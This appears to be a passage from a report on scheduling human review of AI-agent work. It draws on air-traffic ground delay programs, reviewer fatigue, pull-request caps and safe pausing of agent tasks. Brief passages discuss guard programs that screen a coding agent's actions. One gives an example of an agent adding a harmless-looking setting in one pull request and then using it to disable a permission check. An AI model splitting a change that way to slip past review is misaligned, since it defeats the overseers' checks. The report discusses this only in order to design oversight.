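DeCCaF's simulated analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption. Their system, FALCON, divides a sequence of images between an AI classifier and one simulated person. The person improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse with each image. During the decline, the person's accuracy after $\rho$ images is

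$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_0)}}$$

where $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the highest and lowest accuracy, $\rho_0$ is the midpoint of the decline and $k$ is its steepness. With one of the example settings, in a session of 100 images, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first five, then falls to about 85% by the 38th and 73% by the 60th. Only images that the person judges add to fatigue.

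FALCON's inputs are the current image and the number of images the person has already judged. Zhang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. They rewarded it for every correct classification and penalized it if it sent the person too many or too few images overall.

FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods on each of four sets of images, by between 0.9 and 3.0 points. The score was accuracy averaged over every possible division of labour, from all images going to the person to all going to the classifier. On one set, the researchers also varied how quickly the person tired and trained each method on each pattern of fatigue. FALCON's lead was 0.8 points with a person who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Tracking workload therefore seems to matter mainly when people tire.

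Zhang and colleagues also replaced their invented curve with one from a study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best. The decision-maker was still simulated, however, and every image caused the same fatigue, with no recovery until the next session. FALCON also treats all errors as equally serious. It handles only one person, so it can't be used to choose between a tired expert and a fresh generalist.

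A small team may benefit from having its expert review high-stakes items first. In the ten-item example, suppose the expert misses 5% of faults in each of the first three reviews, then 7%, 9% and 11% in the next three. If the expert reviews the five high-stakes items before the low-stakes one, the total expected cost is 3.81. If the low-stakes item goes first, the total is 4.35, because the last high-stakes review happens when the expert is most tired.

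### Automated review as another route

An automated reviewer belongs in the same list as the people, with its own miss rate. Suppose the team in the example has six more low-stakes changes, making 16 items in all, and an automated check that misses 30% of faults. The expert and the generalist take the 12 items they have time for, and four low-stakes changes get only the automated check. The total expected loss is 4.65. It would be 9.15 if the team assigned the items at random while keeping the number on each route the same.

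Automated checks also use reviewers' time when they raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 20% of 60 correct changes, people have to review 12 of them. At 20 minutes each, that takes four hours, nearly half of the 504 minutes that the four-person team in the earlier example planned for the day.

Some of the most detailed evidence on what AI reviewers catch comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by the reviewer. On a combined measure, the AI reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

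The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated people did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. This comparison calls for caution because Kim and colleagues limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who has to pick five will probably leave out the weakest. The AI reviewers did add something, since about a quarter of their criticisms had no counterpart in any human review.

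Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms arose because they knew too little about a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated minor issues. An AI code reviewer could plausibly fail in similar ways, by missing a local convention or a connection between distant files. This is a guess, because reviewing code is a different task from reviewing papers, and companies have since released stronger models.

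The finding most relevant to routing is that AI reviewers tended to notice the same things. The overlap between two AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between two human reviewers. If their misses coincide as well, a second AI reviewer adds less than its own miss rate suggests. When two reviewers each miss a share $m$ of faults and the correlation between their misses is $r$, the share that both miss is

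$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. A person may miss different faults than an automated check does, so adding a person may catch more than adding a second automated check, even if the person is no more accurate, as long as they don't just trust the first result. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers and not replace them.

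An automated check may handle approval requests better than a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, so the choice between a person and an automated check can depend on the task.

### Which work can skip a person

Human review of a change is worth its cost when the extra faults a person would catch cost more than the person's time. If $q$ is the chance that the change contains a fault, $c$ is the cost of a missed fault in minutes of work, $m_a$ and $m_h$ are the miss rates of the automated check and the person, and $L$ is the review time in minutes, the change can skip the person when

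$$q\,c\,(m_a - m_h) < L$$

Suppose a tenth of changes have a fault, the automated check misses 30% of faults, a generalist reviewer misses 15%, and a review takes 20 minutes. A mistake on a help page might take an hour to find and fix. Using the generalist instead of the check would then save 0.9 minutes on average, which doesn't justify a 20-minute review. If a faulty database change takes 40 hours to repair, the generalist would save 36 minutes on average, so a person should review it. When reviewers are already fully booked, 20 minutes of their time is worth more than 20 minutes of repair work, because each extra review displaces another.

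Even a small chance of a disastrous mistake can justify asking a person to review an action. For a guard program that screens a coding agent's actions, Turan set a penalty of 50 for letting an action run when it should have been blocked and 1 for asking a person about a safe action. If every action is either safe or should be blocked, and the person always decides correctly, letting an action run unchecked has the lower expected penalty only when the chance that it should be blocked is below about 2%.

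To avoid missing any dangerous action among Turan's 125 examples, the guard had to refer almost every safe one to a person as well. With a stronger language model, it could safely let through only a very small share of actions. Turan deliberately chose hard examples, so ordinary work should be easier to sort. Even so, a team would be unwise to rely on a model's risk score alone to decide which actions skip human review.

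It is safer to sort work by facts a program can check, such as which files a change touches and which permissions an action uses. The table gives one possible set of risk tiers that follows from the reasoning above, but nobody appears to have tested it on a working team.

| Risk tier | Conditions | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One step undoes it, faults show up quickly, and it doesn't touch money, personal data or permissions | Corrected help text | Automated check only |
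| Medium | The team can undo it, but a fault could spread or go unnoticed first | New ranking of search results | Automated check, then any reviewer who knows the area |
| High | Nobody can fully undo it, or it touches money, personal data or permissions | Deletion of customer records | Automated check, then a named expert, even if it has to wait |

Being able to undo a change helps little if nobody notices the fault. A team can restore an old version of a program in a minute, but that won't correct a month of miscalculated invoices. Some actions are also harder to undo than they look. Uninstalling a malicious software package, for example, won't retrieve passwords it may have copied as soon as it ran.

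Each task as a whole also needs a tier, because several low-risk steps can add up to a high-risk change. An agent might add a harmless-looking setting in one pull request and use it to switch off a permission check in the next.

### How rerouting goes wrong

Moving work away from a busy reviewer can create a queue somewhere else. Suppose one reviewer is at 90% utilisation and another at 70%. If the team moves enough work to reverse those figures, the second reviewer will have the longer queue instead. Moving half as much puts both at 80%, where 20-minute reviews wait an average of 80 minutes, compared with three hours at 90%.

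Air traffic managers plan for this by limiting traffic on the alternative routes too. When a line of thunderstorms blocks the direct routes, the FAA suggests setting one limit for the storm area and separate limits for traffic passing to the north and south. The FAA also has ready-made routes for common bad-weather scenarios, but its *National Playbook* requires managers to coordinate with the affected facilities before using them. A review team could likewise agree in advance who will cover for the billing expert and how many extra reviews the substitute will accept.

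Even a good solution to the assignment problem tends to give the best people the most difficult work. In the ten-item example, the expert gets every high-stakes change every day. Alves and colleagues warn that an expert who receives the hardest cases will look worse in performance reviews, while colleagues with easy cases look better. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and keeps the system's estimates of people's skills up to date.

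The generalist also learns little about high-stakes work. Giving the generalist one high-stakes item each day in exchange for a low-stakes one would raise the expected loss from 3.15 to 4.05. If practice eventually lowered the generalist's miss rate from 15% to 10%, the expected loss under the original assignment would fall by only 0.2 on a normal day, to 2.95. On a day when the expert is away and the generalist has to take all five high-stakes items and one other, the lower miss rate would reduce it by 2.55. Whether the practice is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how often the expert is absent. Having the expert check the generalist's high-stakes reviews at first could avoid some of the added loss, but it would take more of the expert's time.

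Automated checks can become too specialised as well. Some routing methods train the classifier only for the cases it will handle, which makes it better on those and worse on the rest. Alves and colleagues advise against this, because the classifier may have to take over the difficult cases when people are unavailable.

Rerouting a review may do the most harm when it sends the work to somebody who can't judge it. A reviewer who has never seen the billing code might miss 60% of its faults and still approve the change, and everyone else would then treat it as checked. Adding names to the list of possible reviewers makes the queue look shorter, so a team under pressure will be tempted to add unqualified people. The program that assigns reviews should exclude them, even when that means a wait. Suppose the expert misses 5% of faults, the only available substitute misses 60%, and a missed fault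 would do 10 units of harm. Rerouting the change then adds 5.5 units to the expected harm, so it should wait until tomorrow unless a day's delay would do more harm than that.

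## Limiting demand when new agent tasks cost almost nothing

Delaying work helps only if there is capacity to do it later. Airports usually have that capacity, because airlines have a limited number of aircraft and crews and publish their schedules well ahead. A ground delay program spreads this known total of flights over a longer period. In the Newark example, one hour had 15 more arrivals than the airport could accept. If each later hour had room for five of them, all 15 would land within three hours.

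Agent tasks, unlike flights, have no fixed total, and this is the first place where the comparison with air traffic fails. A person can start a task with one sentence, run it again if the result disappoints, or have the agent split it into five subtasks that each end in a pull request. The launch queue can therefore keep growing for as long as people think of things to ask for.

### How fast demand has grown

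*A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) describes an extreme case. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, went from two pull requests a week in December 2025 to 3,400 a week by February. One contributor sent 106 in a day, a median of three seconds apart. The share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to less than 9.3%. OpenClaw was also becoming famous at the time, so the ease of generating code explains only part of the increase. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review.

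Most established projects saw much less growth. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests to 294 widely used repositories in 2025 with a projection from the previous two years. The number of pull requests was 6.8% above the projection, while the share merged from one-time contributors was 18% below its projected level. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 may account for some of these differences.

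The person who requests a change benefits if it is merged, but somebody else does most of the reviewing. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each bears little of the resulting harm.

### What rework does to the limit

If reviewers send an agent's work back for revision 40% of the time, every task needs a first review, 40% need a second, 16% need a third, and so on. The average number of reviews per task is

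$$1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.67$$

The four reviewers can therefore handle only 15 new tasks a day with their 25 daily reviews. Launching 25 tasks a day would require about 42 reviews. The team could handle 20 new tasks a day if the return rate were 20%, but only 10 if it were 60%.

This assumes that every round takes as long as the first. If later rounds take 10 minutes instead of 20, a task needs about 27 minutes of review, and the team can support nearly 19 tasks. But an increase in rounds like the 11.8% cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* would raise the average from 1.67 to 1.86 and cut the limit from 15 tasks to 13.

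Dropping a task after two failed reviews doesn't increase output in this model, because every review has the same 60% chance of approval. In practice, work that has failed twice is probably worse than average, so reviewing a new task would be a better use of the reviewer's time.

### Why delay can't clear the excess

Suppose six people each request five tasks a day, 30 in total, and the team can review 15. The queue grows by 15 tasks a day. After 20 working days it contains 300, and a new request has to wait 20 working days. Holding tasks before launch doesn't change the gap between 30 and 15. The gap closes only if people request fewer tasks, the team refuses some, or the team finds more review time.

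Long waits deter some people from submitting requests, but the effect is weak for agent tasks because a request's owner loses almost nothing while it sits in the queue. An airline with a delayed flight, by contrast, has passengers and a crew waiting.

Adding reviewers can also bring out requests that people had been holding back. Suppose people stop making new requests when the expected wait reaches four days. If the team reviews 15 tasks a day, the queue levels off at 60. If the team doubles its capacity to 30 tasks a day, the wait falls to two days, so people start asking again until the queue reaches 120 and the wait is back to four days. The team completes twice as many tasks, but each one still takes four days to get through the queue. The four-day threshold is invented for illustration, and nobody appears to have measured this effect for agent tasks.

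### Slots for unscheduled flights

Aviation has a milder version of this problem. Some flights, many of them private, have no published schedule and join a ground delay program after the command centre has assigned the slots. Under the FAA's 2014 rules, either staff look up a delay for the flight in a table divided into 15-minute periods, or the command centre gives it a departure time based on the available arrival slots.

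The second method works only if some slots are still free, so planners must leave a few unassigned. If an airport can accept 32 arrivals an hour and planners expect three unscheduled ones, they would assign 29 slots to scheduled flights and keep three free. The table needs no reserved slots, but it doesn't guarantee that the airport will have room when a delayed flight arrives. A flight due at 15:05 with a 40-minute delay would arrive at 15:45, when the airport might already be full.

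A review team needs a similar reserve. Of its 25 daily reviews, about ten will go to rework. It might keep two of the other 15 for urgent tasks, leaving 13 for tasks requested in advance. If nobody has claimed those two by early afternoon, the team can use them for short tasks from the queue.

Airports can estimate how much capacity to reserve for unscheduled flights from past traffic, because every such flight still needs an aircraft and a pilot. A team can't rely on past numbers in the same way if anyone can mark any task as urgent. It could limit each person to one urgent request a week, or have somebody other than the requester decide what is urgent.

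### Ways around a cap

The obvious response to a limit on the number of pull requests is to make each one bigger. Under a limit of three, nine 100-line changes become three 300-line pull requests. At 200 lines an hour, reading them carefully still takes four and a half hours. Bundling also increases rework. If each small change has a 20% chance of needing to be sent back, a bundle of three has a 49% chance, and any sound changes in it have to wait until the faulty ones are fixed.

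A post on the software blog tianpan.co suggests giving each agent and each author a review budget, and lists bundling changes into one larger pull request as an option for those who exceed it. Bundling would reduce the number of reviews but not the amount of code reviewers have to read. A budget measured in review minutes or lines of code would be harder to get around.

People can also reserve slots before they know what they need, especially if the queue ranks tasks by request time. If a third of the 15 daily slots go to vague requests that people later drop, the team has to find five replacements at short notice. Asking people to confirm each task the day before its launch would free most of those slots in time to refill them.

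Contributors can also use exemptions to get around a limit. GitHub's limit on open pull requests doesn't count drafts, which contributors have marked as unfinished. WooCommerce, a project that makes software for online shops, adopted the limit and then extended it to drafts because some contributors had abused the exemption by opening several drafts.

### Quotas in practice

A quota per person limits total demand only if the number of people is limited. In the team of six, a quota of two tasks a day per person adds up to 12, and the team can give the other three places to whoever needs them most. An open-source project can't do the same calculation, because anyone can become a contributor.

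Even so, GitHub (2026) introduced a per-person cap on open pull requests for such projects in June 2026. Maintainers set the cap for people without write access (permission to change the code directly) and can exempt those they trust. Pull requests from a person's agent count toward that person's cap. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that the company added the cap because developers merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023, while a person still takes about as long to review one.

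WooCommerce and SciPy, a library for scientific computing, both use the cap. Evgeni describes SciPy's experience in *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports a similar rule at Kilo Code, which makes a coding agent. Outside software, the US National Institutes of Health began limiting applications for research grants in September 2025 (NIH, 2025).

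| Organisation | Rule | Stated reason | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Six applications a year per principal investigator | AI tools had allowed investigators to send more than 40 in one round, which could strain review | No measurement found; NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few investigators |
| WooCommerce | Three open pull requests per contributor without write access | More pull requests that needed a lot of review but weren't ready | No figures; extended to drafts after abuse |
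| SciPy | Seven open pull requests per contributor, with exemptions | A surge of automated batches | "Mostly invisible", with no known harm or significant benefit |
| Kilo Code | As a rule, three open pull requests at a time | To keep contributions focused and limited | No figures |

The evidence that these caps work is thin. GitHub quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, another agent project, who is more willing to review now that nobody can open five or ten poor pull requests at once. That is a benefit if it lasts, but GitHub chose the quotation to promote its own feature. Evgeni points out that a limit of seven stops only the worst cases and suspects that a tighter one would help more, but he found another project's limit of one unwelcoming.

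The NIH limit is much stricter than it looks beside the others because it covers a whole year and counts resubmissions. GitHub's cap counts only open pull requests, so a contributor can submit another whenever maintainers close one, and faster rejection allows more submissions. If maintainers reject poor work within an hour, a contributor with a limit of three could send 24 pull requests in an eight-hour day. A team can better protect review time by limiting submissions per week as well as open items.

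The NIH rule also has a gap, because an application counts only toward the limits of its principal investigators (Wake Forest CTSI, *Research Administration Network Update*, 2026). Someone who has reached the limit of six can still join more applications in a role other than principal investigator.

Per-person caps also do little when the excess comes from many people who each send one item. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. They found 1,786 from 1,074 contributors. The median contributor had sent one, and the most prolific had sent 52. Even a lifetime limit of one pull request per person across all the repositories would have left 1,074, or 60%. Many maintainers close poor work without marking it, so the true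 pattern could differ.

Academic conferences have the same problem. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) simulates a 2027 rule at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Under the rule, an author who has never published at a major venue may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In the simulation, this blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of review hours. Admitting only papers with a previously accepted author would save 10%.

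The simulation also includes a much tighter cap, under which each lead author submits only their two best papers. The benefit of this cap depends on assuming that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer does. GitHub similarly argues that its cap will lead people to pick their best work, but people who haven't read what their agents wrote can't easily tell which work is best.

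Per-person limits can be unfair when people share work. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) gives the example of a student whose only paper a conference rejects because the professor who co-wrote it has submitted too many others. The rejection barely affects the professor, but the student may need the paper to get a job. The paper shows that no method of rejecting the excess can always avoid penalising co-authors this way. A team can avoid most of the problem by counting each agent task against one named requester's limit.

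### Charging requesters in review time

Requiring people to give something in return for each task they request can limit demand without anyone having to decide how many tasks each person deserves. Review time is the natural thing to ask for. With 20-minute reviews and 1.67 reviews per task, a new task uses about 33 minutes of reviewers' time, so its requester would spend 33 minutes reviewing other people's tasks.

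The six people who each request five tasks a day would then each have to do two hours and 47 minutes of review a day. If they all do this, the team has enough review time for all 30 tasks. If they decide that some tasks aren't worth 33 minutes of their time, they request fewer. Either way, demand and review time stay in balance. A quota achieves this only if somebody sets it correctly and keeps it up to date.

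If people earn new agent tasks by reviewing changes, they may review badly. Someone who wants five more tasks has a reason to approve five changes without reading them, or to have an agent do it, so only reviews that meet the team's written standard should count. The scheme also excludes people who can't yet review the code. A new employee could earn tasks through other work, such as writing tests, but that wouldn't add review time.

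Some organisations have been rewarding submissions rather than limiting them. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, paid people who reported security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30 as AI-generated reports arrived. If each report takes 20 minutes to check, the time needed to find a valid one would rise from about two hours to between seven and ten. curl ended the rewards in January 2026. A company that ranks its developers by merged pull requests also rewards volume, and would probably do better to end that ranking before it introduces a charge for submissions.

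### Letting old requests expire

Expiry keeps a queue from growing forever. If the team receives 30 requests a day and deletes any request it hasn't started within three days, the queue levels off at about 90. The team still completes 15 a day, and the other 15 expire.

If the team takes the oldest tasks first, the ones that do start will have waited almost three days. Taking the newest first would remove most of that wait without changing the number completed, but whose work gets done would then depend on lucky timing. A useful task is also as likely to expire as a pointless one, unless people renew the tasks they care about.

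Renewing a submission has to take some human effort, or agents will submit everything again. Hora and colleagues describe a rule like this at Vitest, a software-testing project. Maintainers apply the label "maybe automated" to pull requests that seem to have no human involvement, and these close after three days unless a person responds. A committed contributor only has to reply once, but the rule won't stop someone whose agent can write a convincing reply.

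### Rejecting work before anyone reviews it

Open-source projects use rejection far more than quotas. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions in the 281 AI policies they examined. Of these, 91 involved closing pull requests with little or no review, and only three limited the number of pull requests. When Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, 73% said they were likely to tighten automated checks, and 71% said they were likely to close submissions without review if they had obvious warning signs. These figures show which methods maintainers prefer but not whether those methods work, and Hora and colleagues note that the effect on legitimate contributors is unknown.

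Rejecting bad changes is much less effective when agents can retry without limit. Suppose a bad change has an independent 50% chance of passing an automatic filter on each attempt, and an agent revises and resubmits every rejected change. About 97% of bad changes will then get through within five attempts. The team can prevent this by counting every attempt against the requester's quota.

A program can check whether a change is small enough, passes its tests and has a named owner. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also wanted a reason grounded in the project and a contributor who answers questions, which are harder to check automatically. For academic papers, *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes that AI models verify the data and analysis, while people judge only a 1,500-word brief on whether the work is worthwhile. A team could similarly ask for a few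 lines on why a task is worthwhile before launching it. The proposal is untested, and an agent could also write the brief.

Duplicates are probably the safest requests to reject. More than ten people independently tried to add the same search feature to OpenClaw, and six fixed the same bug. A quota would not have prevented this, since each person may have sent only one change. A launch queue could compare requests before any agent starts and put people who want the same change on one task.

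The most drastic limit is to refuse all outside code. Even before it introduced the cap, GitHub let projects restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, describes two projects that automatically close every outside pull request. One of them, an agent framework called Flue, turns each into a bug report or a discussion, and its maintainers have their own agents write the code for the ideas they choose. They avoid reviewing strangers' code but still have to read the reports. GitHub is now developing a limit on those too.

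A company team knows who its requesters are, so it can start with individual quotas that total 15 tasks a day and let people earn additional tasks by reviewing. An open project can't cap its total that way, so it has to rely more on rejecting tasks and limiting repeat attempts.

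## Handling tasks that cannot be paused partway

An aircraft can wait at the gate for hours, but once it is flying it has to land before its fuel runs out. Ground delay programs therefore exempt flights that have already taken off and assign the delay to those still on the ground. This is the second place where the comparison with agents fails, because many agent tasks can stop partway and resume days later. Others reach a point where stopping would leave a database half converted or a customer waiting on the phone.

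### The airborne exemption

Demand and the airport's reduced capacity almost completely determine the total delay in a ground delay program. Vossen, Ball and colleagues (2003), in *A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management*, point out that exempting some flights therefore shifts more of the delay to the others. For example, 300 minutes of delay spread over 30 flights averages ten minutes each, but if ten of those flights are exempt because they are already in the air, the other 20 wait an average of 15 minutes.

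Controllers can still slow an airborne flight or make it circle, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Ground Delay Program Revision* (2024) assumes that a minute of delay costs 2.5 times as much in the air as on the ground. The planning model in *Balancing adaptability and predictability* (2026) treats exempt flights as fixed arrivals and sets departure times only for the rest.

The same exemption applied on 13 November 2026, when the FAA stopped departures across the United States after a communications failure. Aircraft already flying could continue to their destinations, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Is There a Nationwide Ground Stop Today* (2026). More than 3,000 flights were on their way to American airports at the time, according to Flightradar24 data in The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). Some passengers who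 had just landed had to stay on board because their aircraft couldn't reach a gate. WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reported that the stop lasted about four hours. Similarly, a team that halts all launches will still need reviewers for the tasks already running.

### Which tasks can stop

At a checkpoint, a program saves a task's state so that the task can stop and resume later. Aviation's nearest equivalent is an intermediate landing. Under the FAA's 2014 rules, a flight can absorb its delay by landing at another airport on the way. This requires a runway, a parking space and a second take-off, whereas a stopped agent needs only some storage.

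*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's state is its context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered, all of which a program can always restore by cutting the record back to an earlier point. The state of the world includes whatever the agent has changed outside itself, and a program can undo only some of those changes.

An agent that is drafting a change in its own copy of the code can stop at almost any point. But if it has locked a table of customer records, an hour's wait for a reviewer keeps everyone else from editing them for that hour. A live session with a bank's website may end after a few idle minutes, and a supplier left waiting on the phone will eventually hang up. A half-finished data migration can leave some records in the old format and some in the new. Saving the agent's state doesn't prevent these problems,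 because they arise in systems and people outside the agent.

Often only a short part of a task cannot be paused. A migration might involve two hours of preparation and tests on a copy, then ten minutes of changes to the live database. The team can pause the task at any point during the first two hours, so it should classify each stretch of work, rather than the whole task, as pausable or not.

### How frameworks save a task and resume it

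When an agent needs a person's input, an agent framework (a software library for building agents) typically saves the task's progress to a file or database, suspends the run, and resumes from that record when the person responds. The program running the agent can shut down in between, so a wait of several days is practical.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that they differ in whether they rerun work completed before a pause. If a step emails a supplier and then waits for approval of a payment, LlamaIndex Workflows replays the step from its beginning when the answer arrives, so the supplier gets a second email unless the developer has guarded against it. According to its documentation, developers should put the wait early and make any preceding work safe to repeat. LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks and reuses them, but it repeated recorded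 work after Khan forcibly killed the process. CrewAI repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation.

The most worrying result for approvals is that when several processes resumed the same paused task at once, all of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test configurations. A server might trigger this by delivering a reviewer's answer twice, so one approval could produce two payments. Khan's fix makes each process first claim the approval in a shared record, and only one can succeed.

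Khan tested particular versions and has not yet released the data. The tests show that these faults can happen but don't measure how often. Still, a team that pauses its agents more often will run into them more often. Before it starts pacing approvals, the team could test for the faults by pausing a harmless task, sending the answer twice, killing the process partway, and counting how many times the action happens.

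### What can go wrong during the wait

Ordinary software guards against repeated actions with an idempotency key, a unique number attached to each request. If the same number arrives twice, the receiver ignores the second request. Wang and colleagues explain that these keys are less reliable for agents, because the language model writes the request again and the new version may not match the old key. A team can reduce the risk by saving the exact request before the pause and sending the saved copy afterwards.

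An error message doesn't prove that an action failed, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes. A payment can go through even if its confirmation is lost. The agent should look up the payment before trying again, and if it can't, a person should. Software meant to resume tasks reliably may not cover this case. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a formal proof of reliability for Durable Functions, a system for long-running programs, excludes calls to outside services because retrying them can produce duplicates.

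Credentials can also expire while an agent waits for review. If an agent's credential lasts one hour and the reviewer answers after two, the agent resumes without permission to do what the reviewer has just approved. It can request a new credential if it hasn't changed anything yet. Halfway through a migration, it may be unable to finish the work or undo it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep their state over time, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism and none that measured whether an agent could undo its external actions after its authority had lapsed.

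The facts behind an approval can go out of date. If a reviewer approves deleting 40 inactive accounts on Monday, and three of them are active again when the agent resumes on Thursday, the agent should ask again before deleting anything. Each approval request should therefore list the facts the decision depends on, and the agent should recheck them just before it acts.

### Sorting tasks and approving a stretch in advance

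The table gives a possible way to sort work, based on these problems. It is a proposal and not a tested standard.

| When it can pause | Example | Where it waits for a person | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Drafting a change in a private copy of the code | Wherever it is | Stays paused |
| Only at checkpoints | Updating 50 customer records one at a time | After a complete record | Stays at the checkpoint |
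| Not at all | Converting a live database | Before the stretch begins | Carries out a prepared default |

Before a stretch of work that cannot be interrupted, the agent should stop at the last checkpoint and request approval for the whole stretch. The request lists the actions, the longest time they should take, the conditions that must hold, and the plan if something goes wrong. The scheduling program then starts the stretch only when a reviewer will be available throughout, so all planned waiting happens while the task can still wait safely. Similarly, a flight in a ground delay program takes off with a landing slot already assigned.

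Questions can still arise during the stretch, so the agent needs a safe default, which is what it does if nobody answers by a deadline. For an ordinary approval request, the default is to take no action. That would be a bad choice while a table is locked, so a migration's default might be to restore the old copy and release the lock. An agent on the phone could agree to nothing and promise that a person will call back. The deadline has to leave enough time for the default:

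$$\text{longest wait} = \text{time until the session or lock expires} - \text{time the default needs} - \text{margin}$$

If a session expires in 15 minutes and closing it safely takes four, an agent that keeps a one-minute margin can wait ten minutes for a person. A pilot circling an airport makes a similar calculation, because the plane must leave for another airport while it still has enough fuel to get there.

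A task that falls back on its default should get priority when it tries again. Similarly, the FAA's 2014 rules allow diverted flights to get priority over other flights when many have diverted.

Uninterruptible tasks also get priority for review, so people may label too many of their tasks uninterruptible. Exemptions in aviation can be unfair even when nobody abuses them. Vossen and colleagues studied eight programs at Boston in early 2001, in which planners could exempt flights already in the air and flights from distant airports. The exemptions added an average of 11.7 minutes per flight to one major airline's delays and 18.2 minutes to a smaller airline's. Vossen and colleagues propose counting exempt flights against their airline's share of slots, so an airline with many exemptions takes more delay on its other flights. A team could similarly count an uninterruptible task, and the reviewer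 time reserved for it, against the requester's quota.

### Compensating actions and sagas

Some defaults require the agent to undo steps it has already completed. In a conventional database transaction, either all the changes take effect or none do, and the database may lock the data until the end. This is impractical when a task takes hours or involves several companies' systems. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a series of smaller transactions, each with a compensating action that can undo its effects. If $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are the steps, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ undo the first two, a failure at the third step leads to the sequence

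$$T_1,\; T_2,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

A saga can break one long uninterruptible task into short steps with checkpoints between them. For example, an agent organising a training day might book a room, order lunch and then try to hire a speaker. If it can't hire one, it cancels the lunch and then the room. Nothing has to stay locked between steps, so the agent can pause there.

Compensation often can't restore everything. The caterer may charge a cancellation fee, for example. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives the example of a deposit that no compensating action can recover, and argues that the user is owed a decision in such cases. An agent should therefore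 leave irreversible steps until last where it can, and ask a person immediately before taking them.

Letting a language model improvise compensating actions is risky. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that generates these actions while it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* argues that because SagaLLM relies on prompts to find each compensating action and its inputs, a model's mistake can also spoil the repair. People can instead write and test a compensating action for each tool before agents use the tool.

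Papers also disagree over whether compensation needs separate authorisation. *Agent libOS* treats it as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* would include it in the agent's original credential, because an agent on another system may otherwise have no remedy available when a task fails, though it calls this "highly contestable". For a team short of reviewers, approving an action and its remedy together avoids a second request during an emergency. Separate approval makes more sense when the remedy could itself do serious damage, for example by deleting records.

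Returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint often won't rescue the task. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. According to a language model's reading of the records, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### How many reviewers to keep free

Suppose three migrations are in their uninterruptible stretches at once. Each has an independent 20% chance of needing a person in the same ten minutes, and each call occupies one reviewer for the whole period. The chance that at least two need a person is

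$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

One reserved reviewer is therefore insufficient about 10% of the time.

| Reviewers reserved | Chance that a task needs a person and gets none | Share of the reserved time spent on calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | – |
| 1 | 10.4% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance. One reviewer is too few 3% of the time if the true chance is 10%, and 22% of the time if it is 30%. Past records are the obvious source for estimating the chance, as they are for the number of slots airports keep free for unscheduled flights, but a team may have few records. With four calls in 20 past stretches, the estimate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

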